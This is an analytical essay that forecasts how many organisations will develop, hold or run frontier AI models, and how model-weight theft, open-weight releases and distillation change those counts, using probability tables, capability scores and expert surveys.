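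The comparison with browser engines probably exaggerates the effect for AI. Web developers test their sites on the most popular engines, so a new engine has to reproduce their behaviour closely before people can use it. An AI model does not have to match its rivals' answers, and a company can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. New browser engines are still possible. Willison records that Ladybird, a browser with an engine written from scratch, had its first alpha release in November 2026.

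Linux is a free kernel, the core part of an operating system that shares out the processor and memory among programs. Hundreds of distributions combine it with different software. Android phones use it too, as have all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers since 2017. Windows and Apple's systems have their own kernels. Several computer makers once maintained their own versions of Unix, an older operating system, but Silicon Graphics replaced its version with Linux, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise ended standard support for its version in 2025. Huawei moved away from Linux for security reasons, developing a version of its HarmonyOS system with its own kernel after American sanctions restricted its access to Google's software.

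Linux and open-weight models improve differently. Thousands of programmers from competing companies contribute to the same Linux code, so a company that uses Linux also benefits from its rivals' work. Developers can merge separate improvements to a model's weights, but not as reliably, and merging accounts for only about 2 per cent of the models in the network that Wei and colleagues built. A better open-weight model usually comes from one company that paid for a new training run, and that company can stop publishing its weights. Running a kernel also costs almost nothing, whereas serving an AI model to millions of people requires a data centre.

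EternalBlue is closer to a stolen model, because its leak gave many parties a capability that one agency had developed. The American National Security Agency built this tool for breaking into Windows computers and kept it secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Within weeks, attackers whom Western governments linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, which locked files on more than 200,000 computers. In June, Russian military intelligence used it in the NotPetya attack, which caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. Criminals also used it to install software that mined cryptocurrency.

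There is no sign that the EternalBlue leak persuaded governments to stop developing their own exploits. An intelligence agency wants a way in that its targets do not know about, so a published exploit was a poor substitute. Microsoft had also released a fix for the flaw a month before EternalBlue became public, and the exploit did not work on computers that had installed it. Model weights keep more of their value after a leak because no such fix can disable them, and they go on working for their holders even after better models appear.

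## How the forecast changes when copying is included

According to the objection, the counts in forecasts based on hardware industries are too low. One way to test this is to start with such a forecast, add the effects of theft, release and distillation separately, and see which of the four counts rise.

### Correcting a forecast of three developers

Suppose a forecaster notices that three companies make the most advanced logic chips and predicts that three organisations will lead in AI. Each organisation trains its own model, keeps the weights private and has plenty of chips, so all four counts start at three.

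Now suppose that each developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its weights to a thief, independently of the others. Three developers over three years make nine developer-years, and the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.9⁹ = 0.61,

or 61 per cent. If the thief is a state with large data centres, a theft adds one holder and one operator at scale. It adds no lineage and no independent developer.

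Release has a much larger effect on the number of holders. If one of the three developers publishes its weights, perhaps 1,000 organisations keep a copy and 20 of them have enough chips to run it at scale, but there are still three lineages. The number of developers could even fall later if one of the other two decides that free weights make training its own models no longer worth the cost.

Distillation can add a frontier developer. Suppose a fourth company already trains models from scratch but is too far behind to count. If it catches up by training on a leading model's answers, all four counts rise to four.

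| | Independent developers | Holders | Operators at scale | Lineages | Effective lineages, by share of holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-based forecast | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| One theft, by a state with data centres | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.7 |
| One developer publishes its weights | 3 | 1,003 | 23 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Distillation brings one follower level | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| All three events | 4 | 1,005 | 25 | 4 | 1.0 |

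The last column applies the formula for unequal shares. Publishing the weights multiplies the number of holders by more than 300 but cuts the effective number of lineages to one, because nearly everyone with a copy has the same model. The drop is smaller if the shares represent computing power. If the 20 new operators together have as many chips as one developer, the published model runs on half of all the chips and the other two models run on a quarter each. The effective number is then 2.7.

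Distillation also adds less variety than the table suggests. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.5, three lineages have an effective number of 1.5 and four have 1.6. But if the fourth is a follower whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with its teacher's, the effective number falls to 1.48, slightly lower than with three. A majority vote would then count the teacher's mistakes nearly twice.

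On these assumptions, the objection is correct for holders of model weights and partly correct for operators who run models at scale. For developers and model lineages, it is correct only where distillation helps a company that already trains its own models.

### Varying the assumptions

Nobody knows the real rate of theft, so it is worth trying several.

| Yearly chance of theft per developer | Chance of at least one theft in three years | Expected thefts in three years | Average number of stolen copies ahead of free models |
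|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 61% | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 96% | 2.7 | 0.45 |

The last column multiplies the number of thefts per year by half a year, roughly how long a stolen model stays better than the free ones. The result is the average number of such stolen models at any time, which is less than one even at the highest theft rate. Theft therefore hardly changes a forecast of how many parties have a model better than the free ones, although a single theft could matter a great deal if the thief were a hostile state.

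The thefts may not be independent. Suppose that each year one spy agency has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into all three developers, and otherwise breaks into none. The chance of a theft within three years falls to 27 per cent, but if the agency succeeds, it gets all three models. The expected number of stolen models is still 0.9, but at most one new holder has them.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts that within a year an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model. Two of the report's ten predictions from 2025 came true, five partly came true and three did not.

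If the forecaster had started from large airliners, which have two developers, the chance of at least one theft in three years would be 47 per cent. Starting from nuclear weapons, which have nine, it would be 94 per cent. The starting number greatly affects the forecast counts of developers and lineages, but it hardly affects the count of holders once somebody publishes a good model, because there will then be about 1,000 holders whichever industry the forecaster chose.

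### A model of how outsiders acquire a capability

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, provides a way to combine several routes. The paper compares policies for releasing a powerful model, which requires an estimate of how long different groups would take to get something equivalent if the developer kept the model private. It assumes that each group has a constant rate *λ* of succeeding, so that the chance of success within *t* years is

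1 − *e*^(−*λt*),

and the average wait is 1/*λ* years. If a group has several independent routes, such as theft, leaks, distillation and the release of a rival model, their rates add up.

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, obtain an equivalent model at a rate of 0.95 per year, and that defenders, such as the many people who maintain open-source software, do so at a rate of 0.70. After one year, 61 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would have an equivalent model. The average waits would be about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If these rates were right, keeping a model private would delay the defenders more than the adversaries.

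Suppose that the adversaries' rate of 0.95 a year consists of 0.10 for theft, 0.30 for distillation and their own training, and 0.55 for the release of an equally good open-weight model. Doubling the rate of theft would shorten the average wait only from 1.05 years to 0.95, while ending open releases would lengthen it to 2.5 years. The split is invented, but it shows how a forecast of holders could depend much more on whether companies keep publishing weights than on how well developers guard theirs.

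The forecasting model's main drawback for counting is that it combines all the routes to getting an AI model into one total. An adversary that steals or downloads an AI model becomes a holder, while one that trains its own adds a lineage, so a forecaster has to keep the rates of copying and training separate.

The model also assumes that groups succeed independently. On that assumption, ten adversaries, each with a rate of 0.95 per year, would have less than a 1 per cent chance of all succeeding within a year. But one public release could supply all ten on the same day.

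In Commey's model, access to the weights is all or nothing, although one version adds a delay between getting them and using them well. The delay could be long for some holders. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, although a single eight-chip server could hold its weights.

The biggest problem is the lack of data. Commey describes the rates as illustrative and lists the time that sophisticated actors need to obtain a model among six quantities that nobody has measured. Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones cannot supply this figure, because they compare the ages of models, not how long any particular group took to obtain one.

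### Developers near the frontier in late 2026

The number of independent developers depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count. In June 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic both scored about 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta scored 155, Alibaba and Z.ai 153, Moonshot 151, DeepSeek 150 and xAI 149. Epoch AI found that the highest score had been rising by 14 points a year, so a gap of 7 points represented about six months of progress.

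Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, report a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The top score rose by 13 points from June to November, which would have taken nearly a year at the earlier rate, so for late 2026 measuring gaps directly in days is safer.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models were behind closed ones on 3 December, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

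Google was in about the same position as Moonshot. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score with an Anthropic model in late October.

| Largest gap allowed | Developers, June 2026 | Developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 2 |
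| 6 months | 4 | 5 |
| 12 months | 9 | about 10 |

With a cut-off of six months, the count for December is at least five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Amazon. This assumes that Amazon trained Ergo from scratch. Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and SpaceXAI are probably also within a year of the leader, judging by their June scores and the models some of them have released since.

The count is sensitive to small differences. Google and Moonshot missed the three-month cut-off by a day or two, and Amazon would miss the six-month cut-off a week later unless it released something better. Developers also move up suddenly when they release a model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, about as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models had in March, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 the following month. The scores have margins of error of several points.

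A cut-off based on computing power would produce a different list of companies. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the computing power xAI used for Grok 4, yet V4-Pro scores nearly 3 points higher. A rule that counted only companies whose training runs were at least a tenth as large as the biggest would include xAI and exclude DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek would rank above xAI on a list based on scores.

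PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of Benaich's report, uses a stricter standard and describes the frontier as a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Three companies also make the most advanced chips, but this is weak support for the hardware comparison because reasonable cut-offs for the AI frontier give anywhere from two to ten companies.

### Where the extra developers come from

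The six-month cut-off gives two more developers than the hardware-based forecast. Copied weights cannot directly explain either, because independent developers train from scratch. Free models may still have helped them with data and experiments.

Distillation might explain Moonshot's position, if the company trained on Claude's answers as Anthropic alleges. If those answers gained Moonshot three months, it would have been about six months behind in December without them, right at the cut-off. But the gain could have been three days or nothing.

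Published methods clearly helped, since Moonshot based the architecture of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's V4-Pro came nine months after Grok 4 and scored better with far less computing power, which suggests that methods have also improved quickly. Distillation could account for some of that gain too.

Chip supply is a simpler explanation for Amazon, which runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and designs its own AI chips. Chinese developers have far fewer chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, writes that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

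Even a small share of the world's chips is enough to train a model near the frontier. At the server price used earlier, $3 billion buys about 48,000 chips. Training Kimi K3 took an estimated 13 million hours of H100 chip time, and 48,000 H100s could complete that in about 11 days. Moonshot would have needed several times as much computation for experiments and post-training, but a cluster of that size could still do that work in a few months.

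There are more developers near the frontier than makers of the most advanced chips, probably mostly because training a nearly leading model is cheaper than building a fab. A leading-edge fab costs about $20 billion, perhaps a hundred times as much as it cost to develop Kimi K3, and nobody can rent one for two months. The lower cost of training is also the main reason the hardware-based count was too low. Copying explains why so many others have a nearly leading model without having trained it.

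### What published forecasts count

Published forecasts give very different numbers, largely because they count different things.

| Forecast | What it counts | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Frontier labs | End of 2025 | 6 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | Models within a factor of ten of the largest training run | Each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 |
| Epoch AI | New training runs above a tenth of the largest | 2030 | 11, with scenarios from 3 to 56 |
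| CFR survey | Actors able to develop frontier models | 2035 | Two or three, or dozens |

dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023), in *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*, put their question to users of the forecasting website Metaculus. In November 2025 the estimate of the 67 forecasters was 6 labs. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), a related question, gives a range of 4.6 to 8.1 around that estimate.

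The question was about organisations that train models, so a stolen or downloaded copy of a model would not have made anyone a frontier lab. According to a copy of the related question on the prediction market Manifold, the frontier labs in April 2023 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Others, including Meta and Amazon, could join them by using about ten times as much computing power for training. The answer to another Metaculus question, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), was already yes in May 2024.

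Epoch AI's scores provide a rough check on the estimate, although they measure capability rather than computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within six months of the best score. At least eight developers were within a year, including xAI and four Chinese companies. An estimate of six is reasonable if the right cut-off is between six months and a year.

Metaculus users expected few newcomers. They gave a 45 per cent chance that two or three new labs would become leading labs before 2030 and within two years of their founding, and a 41 per cent chance that at most one would.

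*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10²⁶. These totals grow quickly because the thresholds stay fixed while training runs get larger. In the same forecast, the number of models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year. One developer can train several such models a year, so if the average were three, 15 models would come from five developers.

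Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) comes closest to forecasting lineages, because it counts only new training runs. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Historically, the median number of notable models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute was three a year. If the past trend continues, there will be 11 such models in 2030.

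The range from 3 to 56 reflects disagreement about investment. In the lowest scenario, only one or two developers keep paying for the largest training runs, but they still produce three models a year. In the highest scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and they spread their money across many developers. Neither scenario depends on how easy it is to copy the weights.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked foreign policy experts a more open question between 30 April and 16 June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses. Respondents placed the world of 2035 on a scale from two or three actors able to build frontier models to dozens able to develop them independently. Forty-six per cent expected concentration and 54 per cent expected diffusion.

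These percentages appear to show which half of the scale people chose, so they do not mean that 46 per cent predicted exactly two or three actors. But only 10 per cent chose the middle of the scale, between 40 and 60 out of 100.

Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether larger training runs will keep producing better models, or may understand diffusion differently. Respondents may also have had different reference classes in mind. Someone thinking of nuclear weapons would expect a handful of actors, while someone thinking of software would expect dozens.

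Two other answers fit this reading. Brandt and Segal were surprised that 43 per cent of respondents thought a binding international treaty would concentrate capabilities, and suggest that respondents may have been thinking of Cold War arms control. More than 65 per cent thought a major open release of a frontier model would spread capabilities. A release immediately increases the number of holders, but the scale was about the capacity to develop models independently, so some respondents may have been counting holders instead of developers. They may also have expected the release to help others learn to train models.

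The survey had no question about which past cases people had used, so this is a guess. Expectations also differed by age, with 32 per cent of respondents aged 65 or over expecting concentration, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49. The sample was mostly people in North America whom CFR had invited, and Brandt and Segal do not present it as representative.

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, avoids part of the ambiguity by asking separately whether entry requires a lot of capital and whether models become interchangeable. In one of the four resulting scenarios, AI resembles crude oil, which is much the same whoever sells it but only very large companies can afford to drill for. Free copies could make models interchangeable without making the next model any cheaper to train.

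### Whether the corrections hold for transformative AI

The corrections above rely on developers behaving much as they do now. They may behave differently with transformative AI, meaning systems that could change the whole economy or the balance of power between states. A company might refuse to publish such a model, or a government might forbid it.

Governments have started to intervene in model releases. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how the American government pulled Claude Fable 5 in June. The government could do this because Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls or rents. Kimi K3's weights can be downloaded, so no government could have withdrawn the model from everyone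 who already had a copy.

The dispute over open weights is partly about what such vetting would require. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, the software developer Iaso (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that all sufficiently capable models should go through mandatory safety testing. Iaso argues that this amounts to a ban. Whether it does depends largely on whether the test accounts for users' ability to remove any safeguards from an open-weight model. If it did, a dangerous enough open-weight model could never pass, while the developer of a closed model could pass by adding filters to its servers.

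Companies have so far continued to release open-weight models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that the US government considered banning them during the summer but decided against it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, but the releases are undisputed.

American policy alone could not stop the spread of weights. Commey points out that export controls on chips may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot prevent a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained.

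If all leading developers stopped publishing weights, the largest correction to the forecast would disappear. With three such developers, only those three and anyone who stole the weights would have them. Distillation would also become harder, and if a developer used its best model only internally, competitors would have none of its answers to train on. Outsiders might not know how good the model was.

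Theft would become more important if open releases ended, because a stolen copy might stay ahead of any free model for three years instead of six months. Suppose better security also cut the chance of theft from 10 per cent a year to 2 per cent for each of three developers. The average number of stolen copies in use that were still ahead of free models would be 3 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.18, slightly more than the 0.15 calculated above for present conditions. Tighter security would therefore roughly offset the effect of ending open releases on this number.

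A state with enough chips might also use a stolen model to design a successor and train it from scratch. The theft would then have led to a new independent developer and a new lineage of models. The successor might still behave like the stolen model if the state trained it on that model's outputs.

Governments could also reduce the number of developers. More than 60 per cent of the CFR respondents expected capabilities to become more concentrated if a government nationalised a frontier lab. If the United States and China each merged their leading companies into a national project, that would leave two independent developers and two lineages. Nuclear weapons would then be a better comparison than chipmaking, because governments would decide who could have the technology and competition would matter less.

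A single average would be a poor forecast of the number of holders, because that number depends so much on whether developers keep publishing their models. With three developers and one theft, there might be 4 holders if nobody publishes a transformative model and 1,004 if somebody does. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the average would be 504, which is far from both.
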